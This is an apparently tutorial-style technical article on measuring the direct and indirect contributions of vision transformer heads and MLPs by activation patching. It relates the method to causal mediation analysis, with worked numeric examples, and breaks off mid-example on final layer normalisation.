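# Measuring the direct and indirect contributions of vision transformer submodules by activation patching

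## Vision transformers and activation patching

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. In each of its dozen or more layers, attention heads move information between patches, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network, transforms each patch's vector on its own. Researchers use activation patching to find out what one of these components contributes. They replace the component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run and measure how the final answer changes.

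The result of removing a component is ambiguous because later components depend on earlier ones. The model keeps a running sum for each patch. Every head and every MLP adds its output to that sum, and every later component takes the sum as its input. Removing a head therefore takes its vector out of the sum and also changes the input to every later component, which may change their outputs. Suppose a head in layer 5 adds 1.0 to the score for "cat", and an MLP in layer 9 responds to the head's output by adding another 0.6. Removing the head lowers the score by 1.6. If the MLP instead subtracted 0.8, removing the head would lower the score by only 0.2, and the head would look nearly irrelevant even though its own output is the same in both cases.

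The 1.0 is the head's direct contribution. The 0.6, or the −0.8, is its indirect contribution, which arises because later components respond. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding Vision Transformers* that a model's final prediction mixes the two, so isolating the direct part takes extra work. They use "submodule" to mean a single head or MLP.

### Patches, tokens and the residual stream

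*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard architecture. The model splits an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of $D$ numbers, and the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. The result is called a token. The model also puts a class token at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image, and successive layers add information from the patches to it.

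The tokens then pass through $L$ blocks. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens that enter block $\ell$, the block makes two updates:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))$$

$$z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread before it enters a submodule. In both lines, the block adds the submodule's output to the old value.

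Within MSA, each head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, scales the results, and applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights summing to one. It then uses those weights to average the values. Any token in a vision transformer can draw on any other, whereas a token in a GPT-style language model can draw only on the tokens before it.

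The layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. They are not. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed for language models that the same calculation amounts to giving each head its own slice of the output matrix and adding up the products. The algebra carries over unchanged to images, so the attention update is a plain sum over heads. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. Writing $a_{\ell,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in block $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the output of that block's MLP, the stream at the end is

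$$z_L = z_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell \Big)$$

ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so each token's final vector is its starting vector plus 156 submodule outputs.

This sum lets us speak of one submodule's direct contribution. The terms still depend on one another, since the model computes each from everything before it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons in language models erase information that earlier layers wrote, by reading it and writing its negative. Removing the earlier output then removes the erasure too. Layer normalisation adds a subtler dependence. It divides by the spread of the whole vector, so a given output has less effect when the rest of the stream is large.

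### Class scores and CLIP embeddings

The model classifies an image using the class token's final vector. It normalises this vector and, in the usual fine-tuned version, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, per class. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

When the classifier reads only the class token, what a submodule writes at a patch position has no direct route to the output. It can affect the output only if a later attention head moves the information to the class token, so what the last block writes at patch positions has no effect. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens instead of using a class token, which worked about as well once they changed the learning rate. In such a model, every patch position has a direct route to the output.

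Much of the work on direct contributions relies on CLIP, a model with no fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. To classify an image, a user embeds a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a standard photograph benchmark, without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled examples.

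Some CLIP image encoders are convolutional networks and others are vision transformers. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes the transformer version, in which the image embedding is the class token's final output multiplied by a learned projection matrix. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used the fact that attention outputs are sums over heads to express each head's term in the same space as the text embeddings, then looked for words that describe it.

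### Patching one activation

Activation patching needs a clean image, which has the content of interest, and a corrupted image, which lacks it but ideally matches the clean image in every other respect. The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the model on the clean image and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted image and save those as well.
3. Run the model on one of the two images again, but at one chosen place insert the activation saved from the other run. Let everything after that point compute as usual, and compare the output with the outputs of the first two runs.

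Researchers typically repeat the third step over every layer, position or head to get a map of where the intervention matters.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank background until it made no errors on held-out images. In one example, the clean image contains a small square and a rectangle, and the model outputs 2. The corrupted image lacks the rectangle, and the model outputs 1. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the clean run into the corrupted run changed the output to 2 only in early layers, while copying the class token did so only in the last layers.

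Surprisingly, copying the square's token from the clean run in a middle layer also turned the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square is present in both images. By that depth the token evidently carries some information about the rest of the image, but not an accurate count. When the clean image had three shapes and the corrupted one had only the rectangle, copying in the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. Huang and Chang ran 20 image pairs and report the same general pattern.

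They patched whole tokens, replacing the residual stream at one position, including everything that all earlier submodules had added there. This locates information by layer and position but does not show which head or MLP added it. Patching the output of one submodule is more specific, but later submodules still recompute their outputs, so the measured change is the submodule's total effect, both direct and indirect. Separating the two effects requires freezing later submodules at their saved outputs so that the patch cannot change them.

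### Ablation, probes and heatmaps

Ablation replaces an activation with something uninformative, such as zeros or its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations, because an activation carries many pieces of information and ablation destroys all of them. If zeroing out a head in the counting model changes the output, the reason may be that the head processed the rectangle, the square, or the blank background. Patching between the two images changes only what differs between them. The result therefore holds only for that difference, and patching will not detect a head that responds identically to both images, even if the model relies on it heavily.

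A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on saved activations to test whether they encode some property. Because a probe does not intervene in the model's computation, it can find information that the model does not use. Huang and Chang trained probes on their counting model and compared them with the patching results. By the middle layers, probes recovered the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy, yet patching that token there had no effect. Patching the object tokens in the middle layers could flip the answer, even though probes recovered the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object tokens well, but patching them had no effect. This last result is less informative than the other two, because an object token after the last block cannot influence an output computed from the class token.

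Heatmaps over the input show which parts of an image most influence an output, while patching shows which parts of the network do, and the two locations need not correspond. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, patched individual tokens in CLIP's vision encoder and compared each token's effect with its overlap with the object named in a text query. The correlation across 100 samples was 0.062. They also single out one influential token with an overlap score of just 0.049, but this is weak evidence because the score divides the shared area by the combined area of patch and object. A patch lying entirely inside an object twenty times its size would score only 0.05. Their better evidence is that several other highly ranked tokens did not overlap the object at all. The counting model suggests that this can happen because attention has already moved information between positions.

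### Denoising and noising

The third step of the procedure can go in either direction. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean one.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that denoising and noising are not symmetric. If component C needs input from both A and B, denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs input from only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising A alone does nothing because B still provides the input. A researcher who uses only one method can therefore miss components that the other would have found.

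Denoising can also overstate the contribution of a late component. In the clean run, that component receives clean input from everything upstream, so inserting its output into the corrupted run can restore the answer by itself, even if earlier components did most of the computation.

### Measuring the change

The usual measure for a classifier is the logit difference, the score of the clean image's answer minus the score of the corrupted image's answer. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) notes that analyses of circuits often use it. A component that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure isolates what distinguishes the two answers. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, apart from layer normalisation, so a submodule's output adds a roughly fixed amount to it. Probabilities are much less linear. According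 to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

The logit difference can still mislead. If it is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that damages the model and makes all the logits equal brings it to 0, which looks like 50% recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals the damage.

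CLIP studies use cosine similarity, in two ways. Kumar S and colleagues compare the image embedding with the embedding of a text query, and express the result as the share of the lost similarity that the patch recovers:

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corr}}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity in each run. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means full recovery, though values outside that range occur. Takatsuki and colleagues instead compare the image embedding before and after an intervention. This comparison needs no text or choice of classes, but it registers any change in the embedding's direction, including changes unrelated to the content under study.

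### From language models to vision

The method grew out of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to gender bias in GPT-2, treating heads and neurons as the intermediate variables. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%; with "man" in place of "nurse" the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. Relatively few components carried most of such shifts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added noise to the subject of a factual sentence and restored one internal state at a time, a procedure they named causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts the noise cost the right answer 18.6 percentage points of probability on average,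 and restoring a single mid-layer state won back 8.7. (They call that second figure an indirect effect, although it includes every route from the restored state to the output.)

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied causal tracing to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. They corrupted the image embeddings but patched only the parts of BLIP that process the question and produce the answer, so they did not examine the image encoder. By 2025, Huang and Chang, and Takatsuki and colleagues, were intervening inside vision transformers. In 2026, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* patched individual attention heads in vision-language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) automated the search for circuits in vision transformers, where a circuit is a set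 of connections between components that is sufficient to reproduce a behaviour.

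## Direct, indirect and total effects in causal mediation analysis

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates causal mediation analysis with a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pill may raise the risk of thrombosis through its own chemistry and lower it by preventing pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't gives only the net effect. The pill is the treatment, pregnancy is the mediator and thrombosis is the outcome.

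Activation patching fits the same scheme. The treatment is the input image, which is either clean or corrupted. The mediator is the output of one submodule, say an attention head. The outcome is a number computed from the model's output, such as a logit difference. The image can affect this number through the head or through everything else in the residual stream at the point where the head adds its output. This second route consists of the running sum from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call it the bypass in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They experimented on language models, but their derivation needs only the two update equations of a transformer block, which also apply to vision transformers.

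### The four runs

Let $a$ be the clean image, $a'$ the corrupted image, $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ the submodule's outputs on them, and $Y$ the outcome. A researcher can choose which image the model processes and, separately, whether the submodule's output is $M(a)$ or $M(a')$, which gives four runs.

| Run | Image | Submodule's output | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(a)$ | clean | clean | clean run |
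| $Y(a')$ | corrupted | corrupted | corrupted run |
| $Y(a, M(a'))$ | clean | corrupted | noising |
| $Y(a', M(a))$ | corrupted | clean | denoising |

In all four, every submodule after the chosen one computes its output as usual. The effects in mediation analysis are differences between these runs.

The total effect (TE) is the change in the outcome when the image changes from corrupted to clean:

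$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a')$$

The pure direct effect (PDE) is the change when the image becomes clean but the submodule's output stays at its corrupted value. Any difference must then have travelled along the bypass:

$$\mathrm{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

For the pure indirect effect (PIE), the image stays corrupted and only the submodule's output changes:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

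The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures the same change in the submodule's output, but with the rest of the model processing the clean image:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

If the submodule's effect did not depend on the rest of the model, the PIE and the NIE would be equal. The interaction (INT) is the amount by which they differ:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

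The total effect is the sum of the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction. Written out, the sum is

$$\big[Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')\big] + \big[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')\big] + \big[Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')\big]$$

Both mixed runs cancel, and so does one of the two copies of $-Y(a')$, which leaves $Y(a) - Y(a')$. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this three-way decomposition in 2013, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply it to transformers. The decomposition follows from arithmetic on four numbers, so it holds for any model and any pair of images.

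### A worked example

Suppose a single number $b$ describes the state of the bypass, another number $m$ describes the submodule's output, and the outcome is

$$Y = 2b + 3m + 4bm$$

Both $b$ and $m$ are 0 on the corrupted image and 1 on the clean image, so the corrupted run gives 0 and the clean run gives $2 + 3 + 4 = 9$. Denoising sets $m$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0, so the outcome is 3. Noising sets $m$ to 0 and leaves $b$ at 1, so the outcome is 2.

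| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $9 - 0$ | 9 |
| Pure direct | $2 - 0$ | 2 |
| Pure indirect | $3 - 0$ | 3 |
| Interaction | $9 - 2 - 3 + 0$ | 4 |
| Natural indirect | $9 - 2$ | 7 |

Denoising this submodule measures the effect of changing $m$ from 0 to 1 on a corrupted background, which is 3. Noising it measures the same difference on a clean background, where the effect is 7 because the term $4bm$ adds 4. Both measurements are correct, but with the same model and the same two images, one researcher could report that the submodule carries a third of the total effect and another that it carries over three quarters.

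Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that noising and denoising are asymmetric. Both circuits are extreme cases of interaction between the inputs. If a component needs both inputs, $b$ and $m$, so that $Y = bm$, both pure effects are 0 and the total effect of 1 is all interaction. If either input is enough, so that $Y = b + m - bm$, both pure effects are 1 and the interaction is −1, which makes the natural indirect effect 0.

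*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. The drug works, but its direct and indirect effects are both zero because neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, as in a circuit that needs both inputs.

An effect is "pure" only relative to the corrupted run, and it can still depend on the rest of the model. Suppose $b$ and $m$ had gone from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. The total effect would be $26 - 9 = 17$, the pure indirect effect 7, the pure direct effect 6 and the interaction still 4. The pure indirect effect has risen from 3 to 7 because the submodule's effect depends on the bypass, which now starts at 1. A corrupted image still has content, so it may not put the bypass in a neutral state.

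### Natural, controlled, pure and total

The controlled direct effect is the treatment's direct effect when the experimenter fixes the mediator at a chosen value, whereas the natural direct effect is its direct effect when the mediator is held at the value it would have had without the treatment. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because without treatment he would take no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor prescribes aspirin whether or not he takes the drug. In the worked example, the controlled direct effect is $2 + 4m$, so it ranges from 2 to 6 depending on where the experimenter holds $m$.

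Patching a submodule with its output on the counterpart image corresponds to the natural direct effect, while ablating it with zeros or an average corresponds to the controlled direct effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that an averaged activation, which no input produces, defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction.

The term "natural indirect effect" refers to two different quantities. Pearl keeps the treatment at its reference level and changes only the mediator. With the corrupted image as the reference, this gives $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, which is 3 in the example. VanderWeele calls this quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, which is 7. He follows Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), which called the second quantity the total indirect effect.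 Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt VanderWeele's usage because noising is the more common experiment.

Pearl kept Robins and Greenland's definition of the pure direct effect and changed only the name. His formula for the indirect effect holds the treatment at the reference level, so it defines their pure indirect effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) instead describes it as their total indirect effect under a new name.

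Pearl also proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, the direct effect of going from the corrupted to the clean image is 2. The indirect effect of the reverse change is $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a) = 2 - 9 = -7$, so the total effect is $2 - (-7) = 9$. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effects, so the direct and indirect effects of a single change add up to the total. They do not when there is an interaction, as in the example, where the direct and indirect effects are 2 and 3 by Pearl's definitions but the total effect is 9.

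A paper that noises a submodule can therefore cite Pearl and correctly call the result a natural indirect effect, provided it takes the clean image as the reference. The quantity measured depends on which image the rest of the model was processing when the submodule's output changed, and the name alone does not specify that image.

### Two senses of "direct"

"Direct" also has different meanings in different fields. In mediation analysis, the cause is the image, and its direct effect is the part that bypasses the submodule. Takatsuki and colleagues instead treat a head or MLP as the cause, so its direct contribution is the part that bypasses later submodules.

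To see how the two fit together, suppose that the submodule in the worked example is a head, and that the vector it writes adds $m$ to the score by itself. A later MLP reads the residual stream, which carries both $b$ and $m$, and responds by adding $2m + 4bm$. The bypass adds $2b$. The formula for the outcome is the same as before:

$$Y = 2b + m + (2m + 4bm)$$

| | Denoising ($b = 0$) | Noising ($b = 1$) |
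|---|---|---|
| Head's direct contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Head's indirect contribution, through the MLP | 2 | 6 |
| Image's indirect effect through the head | 3 | 7 |

The indirect effect in mediation analysis therefore includes both the direct and the indirect contribution of the head, and the same holds for any submodule. Vaidyanathan and colleagues block only the paths that bypass the submodule when they prove that denoising measures the pure indirect effect. They leave open every path from the submodule to the output, whether direct or through later layers.

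The interaction in this example comes entirely from the MLP's response. The head's direct contribution is 1 on either background, because the score is the sum of what the submodules write. In a real vision transformer, the final layer normalisation makes this only approximately true.

The image's pure direct effect is 2, and none of it comes from what the head wrote in response to the clean image. This effect need not be direct in the interpretability sense. If the later MLP had produced half of the $2b$ in response to the bypass, the pure direct effect would still be 2, because any route that avoids the head counts as direct in mediation analysis.

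"Total effect" is ambiguous in the same way. The total effect of the image is 9, while the total effect of the head, meaning everything that changes when its output is replaced and later submodules respond, is 3 or 7. The "indirect effect" that Meng and colleagues measured in GPT language models includes the restored state's direct contribution, but the name is correct in the mediation sense. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both senses in one paper, where they define a pure direct effect of the input and elsewhere report the "direct effect" of individual GPT-2 heads on the logit difference.

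The four runs cannot separate the head's direct and indirect contributions. If the head had added $3m$ by itself and the MLP only $4bm$, the direct contribution would be 3 instead of 1, but the four runs would still give 0, 3, 2 and 9.

### Path-specific effects

Separating the two contributions requires measuring an effect along only some of the paths out of the head. Pearl defined such effects in the same 2001 paper by switching off connections instead of holding variables constant.

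Picture the model as a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second is computed from the first. The researcher picks a set $g$ of arrows to keep active. Each variable then receives the new values of its inputs along active arrows, and along all other arrows it receives the values those inputs had in the reference run. If $f_i$ is the function that computes variable $i$ from its inputs $pa_i$, the modified function is

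$$f_i^*(pa_i) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g)\big)$$

where $pa_i(g)$ are the inputs that arrive along active arrows and $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ are the reference values of the others. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in this modified model.

The effects defined earlier are special cases. Blocking only the bypass gives the pure indirect effect, and blocking only the arrow from the submodule into the residual stream gives the pure direct effect.

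A submodule's direct contribution is also a path-specific effect. Because the residual stream is a sum, the graph can have a separate arrow from each submodule to every later submodule and to the final output. To isolate the head's direct contribution on a corrupted background, the researcher blocks both the bypass and the arrows from the head to later submodules. The output receives the head's clean value, while the MLP still receives the corrupted one. In the worked example, the head then adds 1 and the MLP adds nothing. In practice, researchers do this by freezing the later submodules.

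### Why medicine needs untestable assumptions

An epidemiologist cannot carry out most of these runs. To observe $Y(a, M(a'))$ for a patient, she would have to give the treatment while keeping the mediator at its untreated value, which she can only learn by leaving the patient untreated. Pearl notes that this would mean testing the same patients twice, and that two randomly assigned groups are no substitute. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which every participant spends time both on and off the treatment, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

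The usual way out is to assume what Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, examine in detail. In symbols the assumption is

$$Y(a, m) \perp M(a') \quad \text{for every } m$$

In words, a person's outcome under treatment, with the mediator set to any given value, is statistically independent of the value the mediator would have had without treatment. The two sides belong to different "worlds", one where the person received the treatment and one where she did not. Together with more ordinary assumptions about confounding, this one lets researchers replace the unobservable run with an average over observable groups:

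$$\mathbb{E}\,[Y(a, M(a'))] = \sum_m \mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid a, m]\; p(m \mid a')$$

The formula takes the average outcome of treated people at each level of the mediator and weights it by how common that level is among the untreated.

Andrews and Didelez show how this can fail even when the ordinary assumptions hold. Their example concerns how much of the benefit of knee replacement for quality of life comes from faster walking. They imagine a gene that damages the knee joints of people over 50 and slows their walking. The gene also impairs healing, so carriers who have the operation develop worse scars, which lower their quality of life. Surgery replaces the joint, which removes the gene's influence on walking speed.

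People who would have walked slowly without surgery are then more likely to scar badly with it. The formula ignores that link, and the link does not show up in the data, because the gene has no effect on walking speed among patients who had the operation, and those without the operation have no surgical scars. No one has found a gene with exactly these properties, but no ordinary trial would reveal the problem if one existed. According to Robins and Greenland, whose argument Andrews and Didelez report, checking the assumption would take a crossover trial without carryover effects. The experimenter would have to observe a person under treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person without treatment, which is impossible with a knee replacement.

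### The recanting witness

Pearl (2001) left open which path-specific effects experiments can recover. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered this question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

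Suppose a doctor wants to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics acted as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia must then have two values at once, the value it has with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value it has without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. More exactly, it is a variable other than the treatment that is connected to the treatment by an active path and has both an active path and a blocked path to the outcome.

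No collection of experiments on a population can determine the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness. Otherwise, experiments are enough, provided that no two variables share a hidden cause. In the painkiller example, the effect can be determined because headaches affect survival through only one path.

The paper illustrates the obstacle with two populations in which two thirds of people have a symptom without a treatment and one third have it with the treatment. In one population, the treatment removes the symptom from everyone who would have had it and causes it in everyone else. In the other, the treatment removes the symptom in a third of people and changes nothing for anyone else. Every possible trial gives the same results in both populations, but an effect that depends on a person's values both with and without the treatment, as it does with a recanting witness, can differ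 between them. In linear models, however, experiments can recover the effect even with a recanting witness.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every submodule. When a researcher denoises a head, the head's output reflects the clean run's stream, but the stream that continues past the head comes from the corrupted run. The stream just before the head therefore takes two values at once, as pneumonia does in the AZT example. For a submodule's direct contribution, the submodule itself is also a recanting witness, because the model's output receives its clean value while later submodules receive its corrupted value.

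### What running every case leaves open

Despite these problems, a researcher can measure the effects in a neural network. She runs the model on the corrupted image, saves the head's output, then runs the model on the clean image and inserts the saved value. The weights are the same in both runs, and the first run affects the second only through the inserted value, so the procedure amounts to a crossover trial without carryover, which is rarely possible in medicine. It gives the exact value of $Y(a, M(a'))$ for one pair of images, without an independence assumption or an average over a population. It also works when there is a recanting witness, since both of the witness's values are available.

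The recanting witness theorem limits what experiments on populations can recover. Vaidyanathan and colleagues present it as a reason to suspect that patching does not isolate a single component's contribution, but the theorem by itself does not support that suspicion, and their own proof shows that denoising computes a path-specific effect exactly. Their argument depends on the interaction, which makes noising and denoising disagree even though both measurements are exact. They measured the interaction in language models and found that it can change which heads appear important.

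How to divide the interaction between the direct and indirect effects is a convention, and extra runs cannot settle it. In the worked example, the 4 appears only when both the bypass and the submodule are in their clean state. Counting it as part of the indirect effect gives a direct effect of $2$ and an indirect effect of $7$, while counting it as part of the direct effect gives $6$ and $3$.

In medicine, Pearl advises starting from a practical question. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work without this side effect needs the natural direct effect. The same approach works for a head in a vision transformer. The effect of 7 measures how much of the score the model loses on the clean image if the head behaves as it did on the corrupted one, and the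 effect of 3 measures how much the head's clean output can restore by itself. A researcher who only wants to know how important the head is has no neutral reason to prefer either number.

The choice of images matters as much. Unlike a pill, where the obvious alternative is not taking it, a photograph of a cat has no unique counterpart without the cat. A researcher could replace the cat with a dog, fill in the background or blur the cat, and each choice can change all of the effects.

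Noising and denoising also combine activations from two images, and there may be no single image that would produce this combination. Later layers may never have received anything like it during training. The measured outcome is exactly what the model computes in that state, but showing that the model works the same way on ordinary images requires separate evidence.

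## Isolating a submodule's direct contribution by freezing later components

Splitting a head's total effect into direct and indirect contributions requires one run in addition to the four used in mediation analysis. In this run, the researcher repeats the patch but holds the output of every later head and MLP at its value from before the patch, so only the head's own vector changes in the final residual stream.

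### The algorithm

In the denoising direction, the procedure has six steps.

1. Run the model on the clean image and save the chosen submodule's output.
2. Run the model on the corrupted image. Save every submodule's output and the final score.
3. Run the corrupted image again and insert the clean output at the chosen submodule. At each later head and MLP, discard the newly computed output and insert the one saved in step 2.
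4. Apply the final normalisation to the residual stream and read the score. The change from the score in step 2 is the direct contribution.
5. Run the corrupted image a third time with the same insertion, but let later submodules compute as usual. The change from the score in step 2 is the total effect.
6. Subtract the direct contribution from the total effect to get the indirect contribution.

For noising, the two images trade places.

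Step 3 describes a run of the model, but a researcher can get the same result by addition. In step 3, only one term of the final residual sum differs from the corrupted run. If $s$ is the submodule's clean output, $s'$ its corrupted output and $z'_L$ the final stream of the corrupted run, then

$$z_L^{\text{frozen}} = z'_L + (s - s')$$

The researcher adds the difference to the saved stream and continues from step 4. This shortcut doesn't work for total effects, because the later submodules have to compute their responses.

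### A scalar example

Suppose the residual stream holds a single number. The bypass contributes 1 on both images, and the head adds 0 on the corrupted image and 2 on the clean one. A later MLP takes the sum $z$ of the bypass and head contributions as input and adds $0.5 \cdot \max(0, z)$ to the stream. The output is the stream's final value.

| Run | Head | MLP | Output | Output squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
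| Corrupted run | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Head patched, MLP frozen | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Head patched, MLP recomputed | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Head unpatched, MLP set to 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The output rises from 1.5 to 4.5 when the MLP can respond to the patched head, and to 3.5 when the MLP is frozen. The total effect is 3, of which 2 is direct and 1 is indirect. In the last row, which checks the indirect effect separately, the head stays at 0 while the MLP's output is set to what it would be if the head were patched. The model's output rises by 1, which matches the indirect effect.

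With the squared output, the effects of the direct change and the MLP's response no longer sum to the total effect. The total effect is $20.25 - 2.25 = 18$. The direct change alone accounts for $12.25 - 2.25 = 10$ and the MLP's response alone for $6.25 - 2.25 = 4$, for a sum of 14. The missing 4 is the cross term $2 \times 2 \times 1$ from squaring a sum that contains both changes. The same problem arises in vision transformers when the output is measured through a softmax or a cosine similarity, because both are nonlinear.

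Step 6 counts the cross term as indirect. Subtracting the direct contribution of 10 from the total of 18 gives an indirect contribution of 8, twice the 4 that the MLP's response produces alone. Assigning the cross term this way is a convention, as it is for the interaction in mediation analysis, so a paper that reports an indirect contribution on a nonlinear measure should state which part it measured and which it got by subtraction. A linear measure has no cross term to assign, which is a good reason to prefer logit differences to probabilities here.

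### Which values to freeze at

When researchers patch a run, they normally freeze later submodules at the values they have on the same input without the patch. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define freezing this way in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Researchers therefore freeze later submodules at corrupted values when denoising and at clean values when noising. Takatsuki and colleagues follow this rule in their Diffusion Steering Lens, which turns a submodule's direct contribution into a picture. They freeze later submodules at their outputs for a corrupted image made of random noise.

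Suppose a researcher breaks the rule and patches the head's clean output into the corrupted run while freezing the MLP at its clean value of 1.5. The output is 4.5, compared with 1.5 in the corrupted run. The difference of 3 looks like the head's direct contribution, but it also includes the MLP's change. In a real model the error is worse, since the outputs of later submodules also differ between the two images for reasons unrelated to the head.

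Clean values work if both sides of the comparison use them. With the MLP held at 1.5, the output is 2.5 with the head at 0 and 4.5 with the head at 2, so the direct contribution is 2 again. Noising makes this comparison, and the frozen values cancel because the output is a sum. If the output is squared, they don't cancel, and the direct contribution is 10 with the MLP frozen at 0.5 but $20.25 - 6.25 = 14$ with it frozen at 1.5. So noising and denoising can give different direct contributions when the measure is nonlinear, even with every later submodule frozen.

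### The final normalisation

One nonlinear step remains even when the researcher measures logits, namely the final layer normalisation of the class token's vector $x$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Subtracting the mean is linear, but dividing by $\sigma$ is not, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream. Patching one head therefore changes $\sigma$ and so rescales every other submodule's contribution.

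Suppose the corrupted run's final stream has an unscaled logit difference of 6 and a scale of 2, which gives a score of 3. The patched head adds 2 to the unscaled difference. Its vector also has large components in directions the classifier ignores, and these raise the scale to 2.5.

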